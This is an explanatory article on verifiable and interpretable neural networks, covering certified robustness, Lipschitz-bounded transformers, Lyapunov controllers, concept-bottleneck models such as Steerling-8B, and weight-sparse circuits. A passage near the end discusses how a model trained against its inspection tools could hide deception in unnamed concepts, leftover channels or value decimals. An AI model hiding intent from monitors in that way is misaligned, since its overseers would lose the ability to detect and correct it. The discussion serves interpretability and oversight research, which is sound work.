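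Verifiers do have such faults. The competition recorded 94 wrong answers or invalid counterexamples from one verifier and 1 from the winner. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had none, although its developers produced it in two months with Claude Code. Verifiers also usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the difference can matter when a score is very close to the limit. The organisers want verifiers eventually to supply proofs that a proof checker can confirm, so that nobody has to trust the verifier itself.

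### Limiting how fast outputs can change

Another approach builds the limit into the network's design. A network has a Lipschitz bound of K if changing the input by a distance d always changes the output by at most K × d. Suppose K is 10 and the cat score is 4 higher than the dog score. The cat score can fall by at most 10d and the dog score can rise by at most 10d, so the label stays the same for any input change smaller than 0.2. The same bound applies to every input, so nobody has to search through cases.

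On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz methods work best when the allowed changes to the image are large. SortNet, which replaces ReLUs with special units that keep its Lipschitz bound at 1, certifies 40.4 percent of photos when each pixel value can change by up to 8/255, with 54.8 percent ordinary accuracy. This beats every ReLU network in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. At 2/255, SortNet certifies 56.9 percent, well behind the best ReLU networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) also treats Lipschitz methods as the clear leaders at 8/255.

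The bound for a whole network is usually the product of its layers' bounds. If each layer can at most double the difference between two inputs, the bound is about 1,000 for ten layers and about 10³⁰ for a hundred.

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, applied such limits to language models. An ordinary transformer has no overall bound, so they had to change its design:

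- They scaled down the attention calculation.
- An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which can double the bound every time. They took a weighted average of the two instead.
- They removed the steps that rescale activations between layers.
- After every training step, they adjusted the weights so that no layer could stretch a difference by more than a chosen factor.

| Model | Lipschitz bound | Next-token accuracy |
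|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare, 2 million weights | Under 2 | 60% |
| Internet text, 145 million weights | 10 | 21.2% |
| Internet text, 145 million weights | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Internet text, 145 million weights | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Ordinary model, internet text | None | 39.4% |

The Shakespeare model had a lower loss than a well-known ordinary model (1.29 against 1.47), but Newhouse and colleagues caution that the ordinary model may not have been well tuned. The Shakespeare model's accuracy isn't comparable with the other figures because its task is different and easier.

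On internet text, the model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, against 3.28 for the ordinary model. By the rough conversion used earlier, that is a compute multiplier of more than 1,000, though the formula was not intended for gaps nearly this large. The model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ matched the ordinary one after training on four times as much text. But its bound is useless as a guarantee, because a change too small for any computer to register could still alter the answer.

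That model's true sensitivity is probably far lower than the bound. On a sample of 393,000 tokens, its largest activation was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The model also trained stably without the usual rescaling steps, so the limits helped in practice even though the bound was too loose to guarantee much. Newhouse and colleagues think that a different design or a better way to calculate the bound might narrow the gap.

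### Controllers that come with a certificate

A controller acts on a machine repeatedly, so its designer needs to know where the machine will end up. The designer can train the controller together with a certificate, a second function that makes a guarantee about this easier to check. The best-known kind is a Lyapunov function. Like height in a bowl, it is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step.

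Suppose a cart is at distance x from its target and the controller halves that distance at each step. The function V = x² is a Lyapunov function, because after one step it equals (x/2)², a quarter of its previous value. This proves that the cart approaches the target from any starting point, so an engineer doesn't have to simulate the infinitely many possible journeys.

When the controller and the Lyapunov function V are both neural networks, the verifier has to prove that V decreases from every state in a region as the machine moves. Like local robustness, this is an inequality that must hold over a range of inputs. If it holds wherever V is below some value c, a machine that starts there can never leave, because leaving would require V to rise.

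Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, produced verified controllers for a pendulum and a simulated drone that moves in two dimensions. They also verified networks that estimate a machine's state when its sensors report only part of it. During training, they used a search that took little compute to find states that violated the stability condition, and left the proof until afterwards. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, included the verifier's bounds in the training itself and repeatedly split the most difficult regions into smaller ones. Their controllers were quicker to verify and had larger safe regions.

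Training alone doesn't make a certificate valid. In one of the competition's tests, the verifiers checked 12 controller certificates and found that six held and six failed. In a test based on the two-dimensional drone, the two best verifiers settled all 80 questions, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

These systems are small. The drone test has six inputs and a network with 275 weights, and the other test has between two and six inputs. Cutting six inputs into ten parts each gives a million pieces to check, while cutting 20 inputs the same way gives 10²⁰. The proof relies on a small network that approximates the drone's physics, so it applies to a real drone only to the extent that this world model is accurate. Within those limits, a verified controller could serve as the simple backup behind a gate.

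### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

None of these methods needs an account of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tested whether such an account makes proofs easier. They tried to prove a lower limit on how often tiny single-layer transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list were right.

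There are 64⁴, or about 17 million, possible lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. Running the model on all of them gives its exact accuracy, but this quickly becomes impossible as the lists get longer. Suppose an auditor thinks the model attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. The auditor can then compare how much the model attends to each pair of numbers, of which there are only 64 × 64, or 4,096, and combine the results into a proof of a bound for every list.

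If the auditor's explanation of the model is wrong, the proof's bound is still valid but too low to be useful. Gross and colleagues found that understanding a model better allowed shorter proofs, and that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade how faithful an explanation was. Grading explanations this way avoids a weakness of ablation tests, whose results depend on which inputs and replacement values the auditor chooses.

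The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors", small leftovers in the weights that the explanation treats as noise. If 100 of them each shift a score by 0.01 in a random direction, they will mostly cancel, for a typical total of about 0.1. But a proof that doesn't account for their directions has to allow for all of them pointing the same way, for a total of 1. In larger models, such errors could easily make the bound too loose to be useful. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for arguments about the typical case, which would no longer be proofs.

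*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs for assessing the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism. It cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). The method gives designers a reason to train networks that are easier to understand, since a clearer mechanism may also allow a shorter proof.

### How far this is from "does not deceive"

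Most properties that verifiers can prove have the form "if the inputs lie in a certain region, then the outputs satisfy certain inequalities."

| Property | Example |
|---|---|
| Local robustness | Small changes to a photo don't change its label |
| Limits on the output | The predicted remaining life of an aircraft part stays within a given range |
| Consistent direction | A larger input to a database's estimator never gives a smaller estimate |
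| Stability | A drone returns to its target from any state in a region |

Even these proofs can guarantee less than they seem to. If a network mistakes a dog for a cat, a verifier may prove that it will make the same mistake under any small change to the pixels.

The competition's closest test of honesty concerns European rules that require chatbots to admit, when asked, that they are not human. A language model converts each question into numbers, and a separate network with about 4,000 weights decides whether the user is asking if they are talking to a machine. Researchers generated rephrasings of each question and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them. The verifier had to prove that the network would recognise every point in the box. This test and a similar one on medical questions had 1,080 boxes in total. The best verifiers proved the property for 418 and found counterexamples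 in the other 662.

A proof here covers only the small network. It doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, rephrasings that fall outside the box, or the chatbot's reply, so a chatbot could recognise the question every time and still claim to be human.

To prove that a language model does not deceive, someone would first have to define deception as a condition on numbers. The same sentence can be honest or deceptive, depending on the facts and on what the model represents as true, and nobody knows how to write either of these as an inequality between outputs. A designer could train a probe to detect signs of deception in the activations and prove that its reading stays below a threshold. But the proof would cover only the probe's reading, and the model might still deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect.

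The region of inputs to protect is just as hard to define. Photos whose pixels differ slightly show the same thing, so a small box around a photo is a sensible region. Text has no equivalent, because adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a complete rewording can preserve it. A useful guarantee of honesty would have to cover conversations of every kind, for a model many thousands of times larger than the transformers that are already hard to verify.

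## Routing predictions through named concepts

A proof can cover every input in a region without showing why the network gives its answers. Designers who want to know why build the network so that it first computes quantities people can name, then makes its predictions from them. Researchers have argued for years over whether this necessarily makes a network less accurate.

### The dispute over accuracy

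In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretable models are usually about as accurate as black boxes, at least for tables of meaningful data such as medical or criminal records. One example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 100 pieces of information, but three simple rules did about as well on data from Florida. They predict a new arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three earlier offences.

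Rudin also argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely right, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent. When many models are about equally accurate, as often happens with noisy data, at least one of them is probably readable. Rudin acknowledged that finding that model can take more computation and expertise than training an opaque one.

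Additive models, among the main readable designs, give each input its own curve and add up the values. Suppose a model of heart disease starts from −1.5, adds 0.8 for an age of 60 and 0.4 for high blood pressure, and subtracts 0.3 for not smoking. The total is −0.6, which the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^0.6), converts to a risk of 35 percent. A doctor can look at each curve as a graph and object to it.

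Such graphs have exposed dangerous errors. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a pneumonia model that gave patients with asthma a lower risk of death. These patients did die less often in the data, because the hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put them in danger. Ordinary test scores would not have revealed the problem, since the test data contained the same pattern.

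The usual opaque alternative is boosted trees, a set of hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Microsoft's explainable boosting machine uses the same technique but keeps the model additive, with one curve per input and a few terms for pairs of inputs. Its developers published the scores below. Each score is the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

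| Task | Additive model | Boosted trees (XGBoost) |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 0.928 | 0.927 |
| Heart disease | 0.898 | 0.851 |
| Breast cancer | 0.995 | 0.992 |
| Customers leaving a phone company | 0.852 | 0.828 |
| Credit card fraud | 0.981 | 0.981 |

The additive model does at least as well as the alternatives every time, but its developers ran the comparison, and the heart disease data covers only about 300 patients. In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. They tuned all the models and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability.

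This evidence supports Rudin only for tables whose columns are already meaningful. A reader learns nothing from the brightness of one pixel in a photo or a curve drawn from it. For images and text, the designer must first get the network to produce meaningful columns.

### Concept bottlenecks

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) routed predictions through named concepts in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. One network takes a photo of a bird and predicts a value for each of 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. A second network receives only those values and predicts which of 200 species the bird belongs to. If the first network gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it, and the second network will update its prediction.

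The loss of accuracy depended on the task. Adding the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading arthritis from knee X-rays. In identifying birds, an ordinary network got the species wrong in about 17.5 percent of photos. The error rate for the bottleneck model was about 20 percent when its two networks were trained together and 24 percent when they were trained separately. The designers also needed concept labels for the training photos, which ordinary training doesn't require.

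Training the networks together may improve accuracy by letting the first network encode extra information in the concept values, which undermines the explanation. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose the value for "black wings" is 0.91 for crows and 0.97 for ravens. Both count as "yes", but the second network can tell the species apart by checking whether the value is above 0.94. A user would read "black wings" as the reason for the answer, when the answer depended on the small difference between the two values.

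Rounding every concept value to 0 or 1 stops this kind of leakage, but it also discards legitimate uncertainty about, for example, a blurred photo. Concept embedding models instead give each concept a list of numbers rather than a single one, which recovers accuracy but leaves more room for leakage.

### How Steerling-8B builds a prediction

A language model needs far more than 112 concepts. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs. The company released the weights in February 2026 and a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June.

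Guide Labs first built a list of concepts. A language model with 24 billion weights wrote short tags for 44 million passages, producing about 14 million different tags. Software grouped these into 80,000 clusters, discarded the incoherent ones and merged near-duplicates. The final list, which included some extra labels for tone, demographic references and alignment, had 33,732 concepts, from broad subjects to narrow ones such as ranked-choice ballot counting. A smaller model then labelled all 11 billion passages in the training text.

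Guide Labs tested a sample of 100 concepts by showing people only the words most characteristic of each one. In 55 percent of responses, people judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they called the words incoherent. In a blind comparison, people rated the fit of machine-written names at 3.98 out of 5 on average, and that of names written by other people at 3.50. The machine-written names therefore seem reasonable, but the comparison covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand.

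Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It fills in hidden tokens in blocks of 64 instead of always predicting the next one. In other respects most of it is an ordinary opaque transformer, which turns the text into a list of 4,096 numbers for each position. The new part comes at the very end, just before the model scores each possible token:

1. The known head gives each of the 33,732 named concepts a value between 0 and 1.
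2. The unknown head does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model discovers during training and that nobody has named.
3. Each concept has its own learned list of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies this list by the concept's value and adds up the results.
4. Whatever the concepts fail to reproduce of the original list goes into a leftover channel.
5. The model adds the concepts and the leftover together and uses the total to score every token.

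The final version keeps only the 32 strongest known concepts and the 128 strongest unknown ones at each position, so a reviewer has at most 160 to consider.

The labels show which concepts occur in a passage, but not where. The training program therefore combines each concept's values at all positions into one. If a passage had three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 for "investing", the combined value would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.64. Training pushes this towards 1 if the passage has the label and towards 0 if it doesn't.

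### The sum behind one score

Suppose the list has two numbers instead of 4,096, and the transformer produces (2, 1). The known concept "investing" has a value of 0.8 and a list of (1.5, 0.5), so it supplies (1.2, 0.4). An unnamed concept has a value of 0.5 and a list of (1, −0.4), so it supplies (0.5, −0.2). The leftover is therefore (0.3, 0.8).

To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the total by the matching output weight for that token, then adds the products. In this example, the weights are (2, 1) for "stock" and (−1, 2) for "soup".

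| Part | Numbers supplied | Score for "stock" | Score for "soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Investing" | (1.2, 0.4) | 2.8 | −0.4 |
| Unnamed concept | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.8 | −0.9 |
| Leftover | (0.3, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 0 |

If these were the only two tokens, "stock" would have a probability of 99.3 percent. If a user deletes "investing" and changes nothing else, the scores become 2.2 and 0.4, and the probability of "stock" falls to 85.8 percent. The user can calculate this in advance, without the approximation that a sparse autoencoder introduces.

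### What the exact sum leaves open

The sum would be just as exact if the concepts were meaningless. If we replace the numbers that "investing" supplies with (−1, 3), chosen at random, the leftover becomes (2.5, −1.8) and the score for "stock" is still 1 + 0.8 + 3.2 = 5. The leftover always makes up the difference, so the total that reaches the output is what the transformer produced. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that a model could shift most of its predictive work into the leftover, making the decomposition exact but useless.

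The explanation is therefore only as good as the concepts' share of the score. To increase that share, Guide Labs randomly deleted the leftover during training, at a rate of 10 percent at first and 30 percent later. It then measured the share by adding up all contributions to a score, ignoring plus and minus signs. In the table, the concepts' share for "stock" is 3.6 out of 5, or 72 percent. The average for the final Steerling-8B is 87.6 percent.

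That figure counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can read. Because it ignores the signs of the contributions, it can also overstate the concepts' effect on the score. If a named concept contributed 10, an unnamed one −10 and the leftover 2, the concepts' share would be 91 percent, even though the two concepts cancel and the net score of 2 comes entirely from the leftover.

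Guide Labs originally hoped to do without a leftover. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a version in which the concepts alone produced every score. But when the company compared the two designs in a model with 1.5 billion weights, the version without the leftover levelled off at around 31 percent accuracy instead of 36 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending from four options. Guessing gets 25 percent, so removing the leftover eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing. Guide Labs kept the leftover because it didn't know how that loss would grow with scale.

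Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that removing the leftover from the finished model did much less damage, with only a small effect on several tests. Perhaps the model needs the leftover mainly while it is learning, and the random deletions then train it to work without the leftover. If so, a developer could train with a leftover and deploy without one, but would have to show that this works on hard tasks too.

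Even if the concepts scored perfectly, they would explain only the last step of a prediction. When asked whether to put all one's savings into one stock, a version of Steerling-8B trained to follow instructions advised diversifying. The leading concepts behind one passage were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". These describe the passage's topic, but a model giving the opposite advice might well use the same two. The model arrived at its advice in the transformer's 32 layers, which remain opaque. Guide Labs accepts this limit and says its guarantee covers specified questions about a prediction, not the whole model.

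The company also advertises that Steerling-8B can trace its output to training data. The technical report describes this as a search for similar passages and does not claim that those passages caused the output.

### The scaling study

Guide Labs' most important claim is that the concept layer adds a small amount to the loss, and that this amount stays the same as models get larger. It trained four families of models: next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer. Their transformers had from about 9 million to 5.7 billion weights. For each family, the company found the lowest loss achievable with a given amount of compute.

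Whether the gap stays fixed matters a great deal, because a penalty that grew with scale would rule the design out for the most capable models. The study gives some support for a fixed gap, but less than Guide Labs suggests. Concept models clearly keep improving with compute, and the company predicted Steerling-8B's final loss fairly well from much smaller models.

The study's runs span about a fiftyfold range of compute, not the claimed three orders of magnitude (a thousandfold). The ordinary families ran from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations and the concept families from 10¹⁹ to about 3 × 10²⁰, so the two overlap over only a tenfold range. Steerling-8B used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these runs, but Guide Labs reports no matching 8-billion-weight model without concepts.

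The fitted curves also show the gap narrowing as compute grows. With ten times the compute, loss falls by 12.9 percent in ordinary next-token models and 14.9 percent in those with concepts. For diffusion models the figures are 11.5 and 15.3 percent. If the curves held at larger scales, the concept models would eventually overtake the ordinary ones.

Guide Labs has a more modest explanation for the steeper curve. The concept list is the same length in every model and accounts for most of the weights in the smallest ones, which can't use them well. This makes their loss unusually high, and the curve looks steeper because the effect shrinks as models grow.

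The same handicap may explain why the fitted floor on the loss drops when concepts are added, from 1.857 to 1.193 for next-token models and from 2.658 to 1.942 for diffusion models. The drop is odd because adding a concept layer can't make text more predictable. The poor results of the smallest concept models probably distort the fitted curves, making them an unreliable guide to much larger scales.

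So the true gap at large scale could be smaller than the measured one, or it could start to grow again at untested scales. Even a constant gap would take more compute to close as the loss approaches its floor. Comparing a few pairs of larger models, with equal compute and concept lists that grow with model size, would test the claim much better.

The study's compute totals also leave out the labelling. The formula includes the transformer and the two concept heads, but not the language model that wrote the tags or the one that labelled 11 billion passages. Another developer could reuse the labels, which would spread the labelling compute across more models.

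### The benchmark gap

Guide Labs compared Steerling-8B with six open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much compute. It reports that Steerling-8B's average score is within about 10 percent of theirs. The table separates the company's five tests of general knowledge and common sense from its two tests of mathematics.

| Model | Compute | General tests | Mathematics | Average of all seven |
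|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 76.9 | 43.3 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 70.4 | 35.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 6 points, or 11 percent, behind. The six scores vary widely. OLMo 2 used four times as much compute as Steerling-8B and scored almost 16 points higher.

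Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek overall only because of its mathematics scores. Both older models do better on the general tests. The lead in mathematics probably comes more from data than from design, since Steerling-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 14.0 to 44.4 percent after extra training on data rich in mathematics.

LLaDA is the most similar model, because it is also a diffusion model. It used about twice the compute and scored 10 points higher. The extra compute and its data will each explain some of that difference, and the concept layer may explain the rest or none of it. The other models' scores mostly come from their own developers' reports, so the testing conditions may also differ. The comparison shows that a model with a concept layer can be useful at this size, but it can't show how much the layer reduces capability, if at all.

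All of these figures come from Guide Labs, a company that sells interpretable AI. *Interpretable and Auditable AI Systems* advertises the company's Clarity platform and lists its investors. This is no reason to think the numbers are wrong, and the company published many results that hurt its case. But it also described a tenfold overlap as three orders of magnitude, which an independent laboratory would have had less reason to do.

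### What went wrong during training

Steerling-8B got worse at some tasks during its main training run, which covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about 21 days on 320 chips. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, peaked around the halfway point and then fell by about a quarter. Its score on a test of resolving ambiguous pronouns followed a similar pattern. Named and unnamed concepts also began to carry overlapping information.

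Guide Labs blames the lost knowledge on the diffusion method, which hid more and more of the text as training went on, eventually about 80 percent, and left the model too little context to learn from. A later experiment supports this explanation. After a short period of extra training, MMLU accuracy was 28.0 percent with 80 percent of the text hidden and 41.6 percent when the hidden share varied evenly around one half. The lost knowledge is therefore weak evidence of how much capability a model loses by using concepts.

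The problem with steering is more relevant because steering is one of the concept layer's main uses. A user steers by adding a concept's numbers to the model's activations, which should make the text more about that concept. In tests on 72 concepts, steering brought out the concept but made the writing worse. It scored 1.020 on a combined scale from 0 to 2, while describing the concept in the prompt scored 1.156. About a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly Guide Labs steered toward them.

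A further 150 billion tokens of training repaired much of this. Guide Labs varied the hidden share evenly, added mathematics and code, and trained the model to respond to steering. It also extended the penalty for overlap with the named concepts, which had applied only to the unnamed concepts, to the leftover channel.

| Measure | After main training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.8% | 46.4% |
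| GSM8K | 14.0% | 44.4% |
| Average of seven capability tests | 32.1% | 42.4% |
| Share of scores from concepts | 85.1% | 87.6% |
| Overlap between named and unnamed concepts (lower is better) | 1.907 | 1.546 |
| Steering, from 0 to 2 | 1.020 | 1.148 |

The seven capability tests here include two programming tests and differ from those used in the comparison with other models. In a separate trial, practice at steering barely reduced capability. But the final steering score is still no better than the earlier score achieved by describing the concept in the prompt.

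### Can training on explanations produce false ones?

In a LessWrong post also titled *Steerling-8B*, a sceptical reader objects that the training rewards the model for making its concept values match labels. The model might then look interpretable even though its concepts have no causal effect on what it writes. The reader compares this to the "Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the output of the tools used to inspect it. A model trained this way can learn to pass the tool's checks without changing the behaviour the tool was meant to detect.

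In Guide Labs' design, the concept values supply terms in the sum that produces each score, so deleting one changes the scores by exactly the amount the explanation gives. This refutes the claim that the concepts have no effect, at least for the share of the score that doesn't come from the leftover.

Routing a prediction through named concepts doesn't show that the names are accurate. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The concept's reported effect would be correct, but the user would still misunderstand the reason for the prediction. This is another case of leakage, and training can encourage it because better predictions lower the loss whether or not the names stay accurate.

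One of Guide Labs' experiments shows that a model's capability depends little on whether its concepts are accurately named. To limit leakage, Guide Labs often replaced the model's concept values with the true labels during training. In a trial that phased this out early, a language model's rating of how well each concept matched its name stalled at about 2.6 out of 5, instead of reaching 3.7, but capability was the same. Steerling-8B trained with these replacements at least half the time during its main run. Guide Labs phased them out in the further training, because no true labels exist when someone is using the model. Its final rating was 3.77. The same language model had named the concepts and rated them, so the ratings may share some of the names' faults.

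Steerling-8B's training only loosely resembles the forbidden technique. Its labels describe the subject and tone of ordinary text, so it doesn't penalize the model for revealing a bad intention. But Guide Labs suggests that future training could reward a model based on which concepts it uses to reach a decision. If that training penalized the concept "deception", the model could learn to carry the same information in an unnamed concept, in the leftover, or in the decimal places of a harmless concept's value.

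Guide Labs also claims that models become easier to understand as they grow. Its *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models separate concepts more cleanly and learn them more reliably, while more data brings the concepts closer to their human meanings. However, training directly rewards both detecting the labelled concepts and keeping named and unnamed ones apart, so one would expect both to improve with compute. The match between concepts and their names is better evidence for the claim, because nothing in the main training directly rewards it. None of these measures tests whether the opaque layers underneath become easier to follow.

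### Explaining by example

Prototype models use examples instead of named concepts. The network learns a set of typical cases, called prototypes, and bases its prediction on how closely the input resembles each one. Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) built an image classifier of this kind in *This Looks Like That*. It might identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head resembles the head in one training photo and its wing resembles the wing in another. The classifier was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary networks it was based on. Nobody had to label any concepts, because each prototype's meaning came from the training photos.

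The weakness of prototypes is that the network may measure similarity by different features than the user does. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that changes people barely notice, such as image compression artifacts, can greatly alter how similar the network rates two patches. As with leakage, a user who sees two matching heads would then misunderstand why the network matched them.

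PRISM, an earlier and smaller language-model project by Guide Labs, uses prototypes where Steerling-8B uses concepts. Each prototype stands for a cluster of similar passages in the training data, and the model's output depends on how strongly it relies on each prototype. If one prototype provided 60 percent of the support for a token and another provided 40 percent, a reviewer could look up the passages behind both. But a cluster may contain thousands of passages, and the few nearest ones may not be those that mattered most in training.

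The Prototype Transformer makes the change deeper in the network. Its tokens write to and read from a limited set of prototypes, whereas attention in an ordinary transformer lets every token draw information directly from every earlier one. Information therefore has to pass through channels that a reviewer can examine. Some prototypes come to represent concepts that people can name, such as "woman", without any labels. Computation also grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with its square as in standard attention.

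The Prototype Transformer's designers report performance close to that of leading architectures, but they worked with small models. It exposes more of its computation than Steerling-8B, whose designers used labels to name concepts in advance but made only the last step readable, on top of an opaque network. However, a reviewer of the Prototype Transformer has to work out what each prototype means after training, as with the features of an ordinary model, and nothing guarantees that a channel will have a meaning anyone can name.

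## Training with sparse weights and activations

A designer can give the whole network so few connections that a person can trace them, instead of adding readable parts to an opaque network. OpenAI has trained small models this way and found circuits in them that are simple enough to draw on a whiteboard. However, these models need at least a hundred times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability.

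### Why fewer connections should help

In a dense model, each neuron connects to thousands of others, which makes superposition easy. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights are zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). Each neuron keeps only a few dozen connections, according to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025).

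The earlier example of three concepts stored in two numbers shows why sparse weights should discourage superposition. The dogs arrow ended at (−0.5, 0.87), so the network needs two nonzero weights to write "dogs" into the layer and two more to read it back. A concept stored in its own number needs only one weight to write and one to read. If nonzero weights are scarce and numbers are plentiful, the network does better by giving each concept its own number.

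A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads these numbers and adds to them. Each position in the list is called a channel. Gao and colleagues could add channels without adding any nonzero weights, which gave the model more channels in which to represent concepts separately.

### Keeping only the largest weights

The models learned from Python code that older OpenAI models had written. Each training step had an extra stage:

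1. The training program updates all the weights in the usual way.
2. In each table of weights, it keeps those furthest from zero and sets the rest to zero. If the weights were 0.9, −0.05, 0.4 and −0.6 and only two could stay, it would keep 0.9 and −0.6.
3. The share it keeps starts at 100 percent and usually falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about 1 in 1,000.

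A weight at zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The program also limits activations, so that about one in four is nonzero. One component stays dense, a table of how likely each token is to follow any given token. The table is easy to understand, and it captures common pairs so the sparse weights don't need to store them.

Even a sparse model has too many connections to read all at once, so Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. One task is to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and another is to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string.

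For each task, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could still do it. A node is a neuron, a channel inside the attention calculation, or a point where a layer reads or writes one channel of the running list. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The pruning program gives every node a switch and tries to keep the loss on the task low with as few nodes as possible switched on. It fixes the switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training text. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 percent for the right answer.

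### The circuit that closes a string

A Python string can use single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The model therefore has to identify the opening mark to predict the closing one.

It does this with an attention head, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each token supplies a key and a value, and the current token also supplies a query. The head multiplies the query by each key, converts the results into shares that add up to 100 percent, and uses those shares to take a weighted average of the values.

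The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and it works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first layer respond to the opening mark. One is positive for both kinds of mark, so it detects quotation marks. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it identifies the type.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output as the key and the second's as the value.
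3. At the end of the string, the query is always the same positive number. The head therefore attends mainly to the token with the large key, which is the opening mark, and copies its type.
4. A positive result makes the model close with a double mark, and a negative result makes it close with a single one.

Suppose the query is 1, the opening mark has a key of 6, and 20 other tokens have keys of 0. The shares are proportional to e⁶, or about 403, for the opening mark and 1 for each other token, so the opening mark gets 403/423, or 95 percent. If its value is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, and the other values are 0, the head outputs 0.95 or −0.95.

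Gao and colleagues also tested parts of this account on ordinary training text. Replacing the query with a constant raised the loss less than a fifth as much as removing the query did. Some nodes kept the same meaning throughout the text, but others also responded to unrelated things.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total, including the 9 in this circuit. Because there are so few, Gao and colleagues hope a reviewer could find such a circuit by following the edges, without first choosing a task.

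### The bracket counter and how to fool it

In a second task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if it is a simple list and "]]" if it is a list inside another list. The circuit for this detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over all the tokens so far, and chooses "]]" if the average is above a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the detector outputs 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15.

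| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | "]", correct |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | "]]", correct |
| Simple list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | "]]", wrong |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]", wrong |

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit and then produced them. A comment containing unmatched brackets made the model close a simple list with "]]", and a very long nested list made it close the list with "]". The long lists caused errors in the pruned circuit, the full model, and dense models of similar capability.

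This is stronger evidence than a low loss after pruning, because the account predicted results that nobody had used to construct it. This also suggests that studying a readable model can reveal a fault in an ordinary model whose internals nobody has analyzed.

The bracket counter was harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out further parts with another 1,217 edges. They doubt that anyone could trace it without the task as a guide. They studied only three circuits by hand, chosen because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string, was only partly understandable.

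### Circuit size and model size

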